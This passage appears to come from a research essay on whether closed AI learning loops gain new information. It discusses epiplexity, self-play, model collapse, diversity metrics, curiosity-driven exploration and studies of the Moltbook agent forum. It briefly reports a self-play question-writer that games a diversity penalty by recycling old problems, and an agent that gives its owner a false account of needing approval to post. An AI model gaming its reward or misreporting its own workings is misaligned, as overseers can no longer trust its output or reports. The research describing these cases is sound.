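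The epiplexity of these outcomes is tiny because the pattern fits into one line of code. Nobody knows a rule for chess that is both short and fast to compute. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules of the game alone, yet Finzi and colleagues point out that its weights store megabytes of information.

Finzi and colleagues say AlphaZero runs in a closed environment, whereas Zenil and colleagues say self-play isn't closed in the sense that matters, because the rules and the winning condition don't depend on what the player has learned so far. They agree about what happens but disagree about whether "closed" should mean that nothing arrives from outside or that nothing independent can correct the player.

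Zenil and colleagues also agree that a learner can gain usable knowledge from data that stay the same. In their example, one of $n$ positions contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. The complete list reveals the position $M$, but a learner with time to inspect only $b$ entries gets, on average,

$$I(M;T_b) = \log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits, where $T_b$ is the record of what it has inspected. With eight entries, inspecting four gives 2 of the possible 3 bits. More time gives the learner more of the information, but never more than the list contains.

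*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that set their own problems, solve them and judge the answers. All three activities use the same weights, so they create no new Shannon information. The models can still learn from the results, because setting or checking a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, multiplying two large primes is much faster than recovering them from their product.

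The problems must be hard enough to teach the learner something, but not so hard that the answers look like noise. Liu and colleagues mention a self-play system whose question-writer drifted towards trivial problems such as $f(x)=x$. They also argue that a model of fixed size can absorb only so much structure, and that a loop without outside sources will eventually run out of things to learn. A loop that plays chess may run for a very long time before reaching that limit, but one that only rewords ten claims could reach it in the first round.

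### Checkers, executors and instruments

A useful test of whether a component brings in outside information is whether someone with unlimited computing power could have predicted its output from what was already inside the boundary. This test does not determine whether the component can correct the model's mistakes.

| Component | Output predictable from inside the loop? | Independent of the model's opinion? |
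|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes |
| Executor running fixed code on fixed inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Timer measuring that code on a real computer | Not entirely | Yes |
| Working laboratory instrument | No | Yes |
| Copy of the model acting as judge | Yes, given the random seed | No |

Like the scorer in a code-editing loop, a proof checker brings in no new information if it is inside the boundary and up to 1 bit per verdict if it is outside. The checker is useful because it rejects a bad proof however confident the model is. A copy of the model used in its place brings in just as little information and may repeat the model's mistakes.

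Code executors are closed in the same way until the code reads a clock, contacts a server or measures its own speed. Running times contain information about the hardware that nobody could derive from the code alone. A stored set of answers can also contain outside knowledge, but once the set is inside the loop's boundary, checking against it only moves that knowledge into the model's weights.

A working rain gauge brings in outside information. Once the observer knows that a gauge is stuck at 12 mm, its readings add nothing.

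The checked test loop therefore has no inflow, and an observer has to measure what it has learned separately:

| Loop | New information about the world | New structure for a limited learner |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None |
| Fed with repeats | None | None |
| Noisy | None | None |
| Fed with new facts | 20 readings a round | Little at first, more if the weather follows a pattern |
| Closed with a checker | None | Some, if the theorems have patterns in common |

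Epiplexity alone would undervalue the loop fed with new facts, because twenty unpredictable rainfall figures contain almost no structure. A learner would treat them much like random numbers until it had seen enough of them to notice the seasons. But if we measured only inflow, the theorems would get no credit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the same division for agents in general. It uses conditional mutual information to measure what an agent acquires from its environment, and a compute-limited measure of structure when the environment's hidden state isn't available.

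For a loop, the structure also has to be new to the starting model. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional epiplexity that takes an existing model as given. This is the right quantity in principle, but they leave applying it to pretrained models for later work. An observer could approximate it by training a copy of the starting model on the loop's output and measuring the area under the loss curve. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes estimators that use the same kind of training curve but need less compute.

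A high score still wouldn't show that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games, with the moves placed either before or after the final board. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, and after further training that model was clearly better at judging positions but no better at solving chess puzzles. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports a related problem with training a model to maximise an approximation of epiplexity. Under a fixed total, the approximation is higher when the model's internal representation is spread more evenly, whether or not this makes the structure useful. So an observer still needs a test like the theorem exam to find out whether the checked loop's theorems are useful.

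## Whether variety and surprise can separate novelty from noise

An observer who judges a loop by the variety or surprise of its output can mistake noise for novelty, as with the noisy test loop, whose random strings gave it the highest surprise of the five. The observer can also mistake convergence caused by new information for recycling. Suppose a loop starts with 16 equally likely guesses about last night's rainfall, reads a gauge, and from then on writes only "12 mm". The entropy of its answers falls from 4 bits to 0, and those 4 bits are the information it took in. Entropy would have fallen just as far if all the agents in a closed loop had copied one agent's guess of 12 mm.

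### Fewer words, spread more evenly

Variety can also rise by one measure while falling by another. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations, with five runs at each temperature used to generate the training text. To compare the models fairly, Srivastava then sampled text from all of them in the same way.

The measure was *Rényi entropy*, which is the base-2 logarithm of the Hill number of the same order.

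Nine generations of retraining reduced entropy at every order when the training temperature was low and increased it when the temperature was high. The temperature at which entropy began to rise instead of fall was different for each order. The table gives these temperatures for long texts (roughly 48,000 to 70,000 words, cut to equal length within each run) and for the first 13,000 words.

| Order | What it depends on | Turning point, long texts | Turning point, 13,000 words |
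|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (min-entropy) | Share of the commonest word | 0.927 | 0.936 |
| 2 (collision entropy) | Chance that two random words match | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | Average surprise of a word | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| 0 (richness) | Number of different words | 1.035 | 1.022 |

A temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lies between the first and last turning points. At that temperature, the ninth generation used 24% fewer different words than the original model in 13,000 words of text. But its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, which means the chance that two randomly chosen words match had nearly halved.

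A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a 100-word text contains "the" 40 times and 12 other words 5 times each. A later text contains 10 words, each 10 times.

| Order | Effective number of words, first text | Effective number of words, later text | Change in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 10 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 10 | +0.93 |
| Infinity | 2.5 | 10 | +2.00 |

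The later text has 23% fewer distinct words, but no single word dominates it any more, so its entropies of orders 1, 2 and infinity all rise.

Much the same happened in GPT-2. In the long texts, the share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, and the ten most common words, all function words, accounted for the whole drop in matches. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the count, all four entropies fell. The higher collision entropy therefore came from fewer function words, not new content. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on a Jane Austen novel outside the training set rose to 3.8 times its earlier level.

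Sample length matters too. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth generation used more distinct words than the original model in every run, so an observer with a short sample would have missed the loss.

Even a default setting can reverse the result. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, lost 59% of its different words when it trained on text drawn only from its more likely tokens, yet its collision entropy rose by 0.47 bits. Srivastava traced the rise to the model's default penalty on repetition. Without the penalty, the model lost 86% of its words and collision entropy fell by 1.18 bits.

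The third decimals in the turning points are not very reliable, since Srivastava interpolated between the temperatures tested. Min-entropy also turned before richness in a larger English model and a German one, but richness turned first for three-word phrases in GPT-2. No theory yet predicts which turns first.

### Two ways for a closed loop to end

A closed loop can drift towards either extreme. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, proved this for a model that keeps adding its own output to its training data. If the model has learned probabilities $\theta_i$, then at temperature $T$ it writes outcome $i$ with probability

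$$\frac{\theta_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \theta_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a model has learned to write "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time, it writes "cat" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% of the time at a temperature of 2. The next model learns from data shifted slightly by this sampling, and its own output shifts further in the same direction.

If the loop runs for unlimited rounds at any temperature below 1, the model ends up producing only a few outputs, and in the ideal case only one. At any temperature above 1, it ends up almost never producing some outputs and producing all the others about equally often. In both cases, the loop loses the information in its original data.

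At exactly 1, neither ending is inevitable. The probabilities drift randomly, but only by a limited amount, which is smaller if the starting dataset is large. The earlier result, that pure retraining ends with a single outcome, applies when each round's text replaces the previous data, whereas here the old data are kept. Marchi and colleagues warn that even a tiny systematic error in training could upset this balance.

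The proof assumes that the model copies its data accurately, and it doesn't establish how quickly the loop degenerates. It holds even if a limited amount of outside data enters each round, so an open loop can still degenerate.

Srivastava's long texts show movement towards both endings:

| Training temperature | Change in number of different words | Change in collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on the unseen novel, compared with the start |
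|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times |
| 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 | 109.8 times |

All four loops were closed, because the human text in them came from a fixed set of prompts. Someone who took growing variety as a sign of outside information would have picked the loop at 1.5, which had by far the worst model.

### When narrowing is learning

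Srivastava also trained GPT-2 on human text in three control runs. The number of different words in 13,000 words of output fell by about 36%, while min-entropy rose by 0.43 bits. Both measures moved in the same directions in the closed loop at a temperature of 1, but in the control runs perplexity on the unseen novel fell to 0.60 times its starting value. The model was probably swapping its broad web vocabulary for that of a narrower kind of text.

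This caused one of the alarms Srivastava tested to fail. The alarm went off if richness or min-entropy moved by more than 1 bit, or if they moved in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each. It caught all 95 runs in which perplexity had at least doubled, but it also flagged all three runs on human text. Without the rule about opposite directions, it missed three of the 95 and flagged none of the runs on human text. However, three runs on human text are too few to justify a threshold.

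Growing certainty is just as ambiguous. In another of Srivastava's experiments, GPT-2 trained on text drawn only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability. On passages of human text, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of 26.3 equally likely choices to 2.4. But its perplexity on the words that actually came next rose from 50 to 2,189, so its predictions had become worse. Without that second measurement, the model's certainty could be mistaken for mastery of the subject.

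### Different stories, same sum

A loop can look varied and still repeat itself, even with a rule against repetition. In the self-play method R-Zero, the model that writes questions loses reward when they share too much wording with others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty kept shrinking while the questions became more repetitive, which they call the *diversity illusion*.

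Part of the cause is that the penalty ignores earlier batches, so the question-writer can bring back old problems without losing reward. The rest is that wording is a poor guide to what a problem requires. One question might ask how many rabbits there are among 10 rabbits and chickens with 28 legs, and another how many cars there are among 10 cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels. They share few nouns, but both come down to

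$$x + y = 10, \qquad 4x + 2y = 28,$$

and the answer to both is 4.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each new question with the three nearest earlier questions. The share of new questions it judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% over the run. Average maths accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to the 42.6% it had before self-play.

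To fix this, Li and colleagues translate every question into a short program with neutral variable names, then penalise programs that resemble others in the same batch or any earlier round. Accuracy then kept rising for all five rounds and reached 52.6%. It reached only 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds, and 50.8% without the translation. They acknowledge that the method works only for problems that a program can represent.

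Even in the improved loop, GPT-4o classified 53% of the questions in the last round as duplicates. A loop can evidently repeat itself and still improve, perhaps because a solver that gets a type of problem right only half the time can benefit from more practice. An observer who counted only duplicates could have dismissed this loop while it was still improving.

### An average that fits hardly any run

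Srivastava's figures are averages over several runs, which is reasonable when the runs behave alike, but in some loops they don't. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a memory of ten records about an invented company, nine of which contained a false figure that differed from the true one by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight randomly chosen records, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the memory. It couldn't delete anything.

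Of the first 15 runs, eight ended with between 7% and 31% of the records false, and seven with between 51% and 99%. The average was 50%, but only one run finished near it. Chen and colleagues had fixed a criterion beforehand for whether a summary figure described a run. In a larger set of 220 runs, the average met it for 8.2% of the runs and the median for 68.2%. A chart of the average would suggest that memories slowly get about half clean, which almost never happened.

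The split comes from feedback. If a share $f$ of $n$ records is false, and the agent gives a false answer with probability $\gamma$, then one step changes the false share on average by

$$\frac{\gamma - f}{n+1}.$$

The false share tends to grow when $\gamma$ is above $f$ and shrink when $\gamma$ is below $f$. Since $\gamma$ rises with the number of false records the agent reads, chance differences early in a run reinforce themselves. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agent with a simulated coin that gave a false answer 30% of the time regardless of the records, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range, where few runs with real agents had ended.

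Variety can't show whether a run left the memory mostly true or mostly false. A memory that is 7% false and one that is 93% false both have an entropy of 0.37 bits, because nearly all the records in each give the same answer. Agreement isn't a reliable guide either. When Chen and colleagues admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority, the false share reached 99.3% with every model they tested.

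These numbers apply to a memory that only grows and that the agent reads at random. When the agent instead chose records by embedding similarity, the rate at which falsehoods took over changed by 50 percentage points in runs that started with one false record in ten. Chen and colleagues don't claim that retrained models would split in the same way.

### The noisy television

People who build curious agents have known for decades that surprise alone is a bad measure of novelty. Such an agent is rewarded when its predictions fail, because errors are supposed to show what it hasn't learned yet. It may then watch a television showing random static forever, because it can never learn to predict the static.

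*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a simulated television in a maze and letting the agent switch to a random channel, and confirmed that the randomness was a problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) distinguishes four possible causes of a prediction error: too few training examples, real randomness, a model that lacks necessary information or is too simple, and training that failed to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. When a reference model scores a loop's text, its score combines all four causes into one number.

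An agent that ignores everything it can't influence can still get stuck on noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one that got stuck when researchers gave it a remote control, because the TV static then depended on its actions. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) also counts noise the agent causes among the things that shouldn't earn a reward. A language model writing at high temperature is in much the same position, because it produces its own noise.

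Jürgen Schmidhuber's early solution, from 1991, was to reward errors that get smaller over time instead of errors as such. He later developed this into the idea of *compression progress*. Let $L_{\text{old}}(D)$ be the number of bits a learner needs to encode the data $D$ before it improves its model, and $L_{\text{new}}(D)$ the number it needs afterwards. Then

$$\text{progress} = L_{\text{old}}(D) - L_{\text{new}}(D).$$

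A thousand fair coin tosses take about 1,000 bits to encode both before and after learning, so progress is zero. A text the learner already knows takes few bits both times, so progress is close to zero. But if a thousand binary digits repeat the pattern 011, a learner that discovers this needs only a handful of bits instead of 1,000. Progress is large only for material that has a pattern the learner didn't already know. Estimating epiplexity from a training curve relies on the same idea.

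*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards an agent for improving its predictions and tests this in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells behave predictably, and the other half show a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels on every visit. The agent's best prediction for a random pattern is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5$, or about 7.07, however long it trains. Once the agent reaches that error, it gets no more reward for improvement in the random cells, though a reward for error would continue.

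### Novelty plus learnability

Hughes and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to define open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system *open-ended* for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error on item $T$ after learning only from the items up to $t$.

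The system is novel if, for any later item $T$, there is an even later item $T'$ that the same observer finds harder to predict:

$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T).$$

It is learnable if more history helps, so that for any $t'$ between $t$ and $T$,

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T).$$

Random strings fail the second condition because earlier strings don't help anyone predict later ones. A loop that rewords the same 10 claims fails the first condition once its phrasing stops changing. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same two conditions and notes that many current systems, such as agents with a memory, fall between static and fully open-ended models.

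For judging inflow, the novelty condition asks too much. A loop that reads a rain gauge in a stable climate learns something new every day, but the readings don't keep getting harder to predict. The learnability condition is more useful, and an observer could apply it to the test loops like this:

1. Collect the items that are new to the loop over ten rounds, which gives 200 items.
2. Split them at random into two halves, keeping related items together.
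3. Measure a small model's average surprise on the second half.
4. Train the model on the first half and measure its surprise on the second half again.

The drop in surprise measures the learnable part. The halves need to be separate because a model can memorise static, which would look like progress if the observer tested it on the same static.

Suppose every item is a rainfall figure in one of eight equally common ranges, so an untrained model has a surprise of 3 bits per figure. The loop fed with new facts reads two neighbouring gauges on each of 100 nights, and their readings always fall in the same range. A model trained on 50 of those nights learns this rule. On each of the other nights, its surprise is still 3 bits for the first figure but zero for the second, an average of 1.5 bits. The noisy loop gets its figures from a random-number generator, so surprise stays at 3 bits per figure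 even after training. The table adds two harder cases.

| New items | Surprise before training (bits) | Surprise after training (bits) | Drop (bits) | New information about the weather? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random figures | 3 | 3 | 0 | No |
| Readings from paired gauges | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Readings from 200 unrelated places and nights | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Invented figures, in matching pairs | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |

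The test gets the first two cases right, which neither variety nor surprise could do. It gets the other two wrong.

### True facts that follow no pattern

The 200 unrelated readings carry 600 bits about the weather. The paired readings carry only 300, because each second reading repeats the first. Yet the pairs pass the test and the unrelated readings fail it. This is because the test measures the predictable part of the new items, and a fact that nothing else predicts has no predictable part. The rain gauge's serial number, 7316, would fail for the same reason, as would a phone number or the date a bridge opened. Once a model has learned what phone numbers look like, seeing a thousand of them won't help it guess the next one.

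The opposite error occurs with the matching pairs of invented figures, which can pass as new information because invented data can follow rules too. If a model always makes up heavier rain for Sundays, a learner will pick up that pattern as readily as a real seasonal one. Checking the predictions against a gauge that the loop never reads would expose the invention, but the serial number would still be misclassified.

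The outcome also depends on the learner. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a weak learner, or one that observes only part of its surroundings, has the same trouble with a predictable world as with a random one. Encrypted weather reports, for example, would look random to anyone without the key. A drop in surprise is therefore evidence that the new items contain a pattern, but if surprise doesn't drop, it may only mean that this learner couldn't find one.

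A better learner wouldn't help tell isolated facts from noise. If a random-number generator and a list of real serial numbers both produce four-digit numbers with the same frequencies, any score that depends only on the numbers will have the same distribution for both.

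## Whether the findings hold in a live network of agents

In a laboratory, an observer who can't tell facts from noise in a loop's text can look up what went into the loop. This is rarely possible with deployed loops, because people and websites keep adding input and usually nobody records it. The best-studied deployed loop is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote, while their human owners mostly watch.

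Kong and colleagues found that sealed conversations between agents narrow in meaning. Two studies of Moltbook seem to reach different conclusions about whether this happens there too.

### How owners feed their agents

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every 30 minutes to four hours and lets it read and post. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, examined everything that one representative agent's model receives each time the agent wakes. Before the agent reads any posts, the model receives about 25,300 tokens of other text, including general instructions, descriptions of its tools and several files that vary from agent to agent. Among these files, SOUL.md describes the agent's character and MEMORY.md holds its long-term memory. Moltbook also sends fresh instructions on how to behave each time the agent wakes. A typical post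 by another agent adds only about 200 tokens, which are lost afterwards unless the agent reading the post writes something down.

The number of tokens doesn't show how much information each source adds. The 25,300 tokens are nearly the same every time, so most of them add nothing new after the first waking, but a 200-token post could contain a fact the agent lacks. An owner's file counts as input only when it changes. Once written, it is a fixed part of the loop, like the stored file of human text in a retraining loop. An owner who sets up an agent in January and never touches it again adds nothing more, however original the setup was.

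### A stable centre in February

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, from the launch to 8 February. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and compared the daily averages. After an initial burst, the averages were almost identical from day to day, but individual posts stayed very different from one another.

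These two results fit together easily. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between the posts of day $i$ and those of day $j$ is

$$S_{\text{posts}} = R_i\,R_j\,S_{\text{averages}},$$

where $R$ is the length of a day's average embedding, which is short when the posts point in many directions. If $R = 0.4$ on both days and the averages have a similarity of 0.99, the posts have an average similarity of only 0.16. With thousands of posts a day, the average hardly moves as long as the mix of subjects stays the same. A stable centre is therefore weak evidence of recycling, since a network that discussed fresh news on the same subjects every day would have one too.

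Li and colleagues also compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day. This similarity rose for the first three days and then levelled off, so posts didn't keep clustering more tightly. For each agent with at least ten posts, they compared the average embedding of the first half of its posts with that of the second half. Most agents had moved only modestly, and they were as likely to move away from the network's overall average as towards it.

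Reading other agents' posts seemed to make little difference to what an agent later posted. After an agent commented on a post, its own later posts came no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. This fits what Dube and colleagues found about memory.

### Three distances over five months

In September, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. Their team includes two of the researchers behind the sealed conversations. They combined three crawls of Moltbook into a collection of 13.5 million posts and comments written between 27 January and 15 June. They selected 30,076 agents that posted on a regular schedule and had written at least ten posts or comments, and calculated three distances for each agent in each week.

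The *within-agent distance* is the average cosine distance between any two items that the agent wrote that week. If the agent wrote $n$ items and their average embedding has length $R$, this is

$$D_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{nR^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

The *peer distance* compares each of the agent's items $x$ with the five most similar items $y$ by five different agents in the same week:

$$D_{\text{peers}} = \frac{1}{5n}\sum_x \sum_{y} d(x,y).$$

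The *human-reference distance*, $D_{\text{human}}$, has the same formula, but the five nearest items come from a random sample of Reddit posts and comments from the same month.

The three distances can easily give conflicting results. Suppose each agent writes ten items, and two items are always 0.2 apart if they are on the same subject and 0.9 apart if they are on different subjects.

| What the agent writes about | Within agent | From peers | From Reddit |
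|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subjects popular on both Moltbook and Reddit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One subject popular on Reddit that no other agent writes about | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| One subject popular on Moltbook but absent from Reddit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

This happened with real agents too. Two agents, E and K, ranked at the 98.8th percentile for within-agent distance, but only at the 55th and 59th for peer distance. For distance from Reddit, E ranked at the 79th percentile and K at the 18th. Across all the agents, peer distance and distance from Reddit were practically unrelated.

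None of the three metrics measures how much new information an agent takes in. An agent that posted a new rain-gauge reading every morning would have a within-agent distance close to zero, because its posts would differ by only a digit or two. An agent that posted random strings would probably score high on all three.

Lai and colleagues found that the within-agent distance fell by an average of 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks. Among agents compared in the same calendar week, the distance was lower by a similar amount, 0.010, for each week of age, so platform-wide changes don't explain the decline. The agents they could follow for eight weeks had an average distance of 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users and 0.89 for unrelated Reddit posts.

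The evidence that agents grew more like one another is much weaker. Peer distance fell by 0.0024 a week, and the comparison within calendar weeks couldn't rule out zero change. Among the 2,612 agents with at least four usable weeks, within-agent distance fell for 65% and peer distance for 45%.

Agents also moved slightly further from Reddit, by 0.0009 a week. But older and younger agents in the same week didn't differ on this measure, so the change was related to the date rather than the agents' age. Part of the change may have happened on Reddit, since the comparison sample changed every month.

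### How far the two studies disagree

| | Li and colleagues, February | Lai and colleagues, September |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Launch to 8 February | 27 January to 15 June |
| Agents | 38,830 authors of posts | 30,076 with regular activity |
| Texts | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Time scale | Calendar days, or halves of an agent's history | Weeks since the agent's first item |
| Nearest neighbours | Ten posts from the same day | Items by five other agents in the same week |
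| Change within an agent | Shift in its average embedding | Spread of its items around their average |

The last row explains most of the disagreement. Suppose an agent writes one post about rain and one about music, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later writes two posts about songs about rain, both at (0.71, 0.71). Its average embedding points in the same direction before and after, so the February formula gives a shift of zero, but the distance between its two posts has fallen from 1 to 0. An agent's posts can become much more alike without their average changing direction, and the February study had no measure that would have detected this.

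Daily averages across a network can also hide narrowing in individual agents when new agents keep joining. Suppose every agent starts with a within-agent distance of 0.50, which falls by 0.01 a week, and is replaced by a new agent after four weeks. The platform average will stay at 0.485 even though every agent is narrowing.

The short period is enough to explain the result for peer distance. At the rate Lai and colleagues measured, peer distance would have fallen by about 0.004 in 12 days, from a typical level of 0.32. The February study also used a different embedding model, so its distances aren't on the same scale. Running the February formulas on the September data would show whether any real conflict remains, but both studies seem likely to be right, and the network's centre was stable while many of its agents narrowed.

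The collection spans nearly five months, but only 7,646 of its 30,076 agents were active in more than one week, and half wrote 20 items or fewer. The decline over the first four weeks is based on 1,793 agents. Long-lived agents also seem to be unusual. The 2,525 with at least four usable weeks and an identifiable owner had a median within-agent distance of 0.52 in their first week, compared with 0.17 for the full 30,076. So the finding that agents' output narrows with age applies to a small and unusually varied group.

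### What the owners of novel agents did

About one in eight agents resisted the narrowing, ranking in the top fifth for both within-agent and peer distance. To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, some of highly novel agents and some of more typical ones.

Owners of agents with varied output tended to value novelty for its own sake and to supply broad material. One said he gave his agent "a library card", meaning long conversations about books, culture and his own life. Another started his agent on the cost of food, then widened its topic to finance after noticing that its replies had become repetitive. Agents that differed from their peers tended to have more unusual material. One owner supplied theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to use something unrelated to AI. Owners of less novel agents also noticed repetition, but it bothered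 them less. One of them didn't much care what his agent wrote, as long as it earned upvotes and nobody flagged it as spam.

A survey of 53 owners gave this some support. Their agents all ranked above the midpoint for peer distance, so the survey couldn't compare owners of agents with high and low peer distance, but it could compare them by within-agent distance and by distance from Reddit. When Lai and colleagues split the owners by within-agent distance, originality was among the top criteria for 69% of the high group and 39% of the low group. Both groups changed their agents' setups about equally often, but in their latest change, 13 of 33 owners in the high group had adjusted model settings, tools or information sources, compared with one of 17 in the low group.

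New material from owners may well have kept these agents' output novel, but the survey doesn't establish this. The answer that best separates the groups combines information sources with model settings, and raising the temperature would increase within-agent distance without adding any facts. The survey also had about 30 questions, so one or two such differences could be due to chance.

The interviews have a more basic limitation. Lai and colleagues chose agents by their measured novelty and then asked the owners to recall what they had done, but an owner may put more effort into an agent because it already writes interesting things. The agents also ran on different models, and some had much narrower tasks than others. In several cases, the researchers had told owners that their agent stood out, which could have influenced their answers. Lai and colleagues therefore describe the owners' practices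 as candidate mechanisms, not causes.

Asking the agents can't replace checking a log, because their answers may be wrong. One agent reported that it couldn't post a reply without its owner's approval, but the owner said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

Some evidence suggests that novelty spreads. In weeks when a community had a larger share of novel agents, the other agents' posts were more varied, by about 0.3% for each extra percentage point. But the result was clearly above zero in only two of six versions of the analysis, and news that reached everyone in the community could produce the same pattern.

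### How much people wrote themselves

Some of the novelty may not have come from agents. Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post. Holtz (2026) studied the network's first three and a half days in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* and couldn't verify that the content came from autonomous agents rather than people or simple bots. During that period, 34% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16% of all messages.

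Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only when OpenClaw wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who tells it to post will make the intervals less even. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Of six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a crustacean religion, none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

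After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the idea that agents that post irregularly have attentive owners. However, the timing categories had no significant relationship with promotional language or the other signs of human prompting that Li looked for in the text.

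A single outage can also make an automatic agent's timing look human-influenced, unless the analyst leaves out the gap it causes. For example, an agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5.

Other evidence also suggests human involvement. Li cites security researchers who traced a claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists who found that a security hole let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours. People probably prompted a large share of the early posts, but nobody knows how many they wrote. The September study probably has fewer agents driven by hand, because it kept only those with fairly regular timing.

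Even a perfect count of human prompts wouldn't measure the inflow of new information. An owner who types "post something now" disturbs the agent's posting rhythm but adds almost no information. An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still take in a lot if its owner loads a new book into it.

### The record that would have settled it

To trace the novelty to its source, researchers would need the following for each post:

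1. Everything the model received before writing it, including the agent's files, Moltbook's instructions, other agents' posts and the results of any tools.
2. Dated versions of the owner's files and messages, so that new material stands out from old.
3. The model and its settings.
4. The text as the model wrote it, alongside the text that appeared on Moltbook.

With this record, an observer could check whether a new idea first appeared in the owner's material, in another agent's post, in a tool result or in a human edit. If it appeared in none of these, it came from the model's weights or from chance. If it appeared in the owner's material, a twin run without that material would show whether the agent needed it to produce the idea.

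The record wouldn't solve the problem of choosing agents by their novelty. To avoid that, researchers could pick agents at random, then ask half of the owners to add unfamiliar material every week and the other half to add reworded versions of what their agents already had. If only the first group of agents stayed varied, the new material would probably be the reason. OpenClaw already has to assemble most of the first item on the list before every post, but it discards the session's context afterwards.
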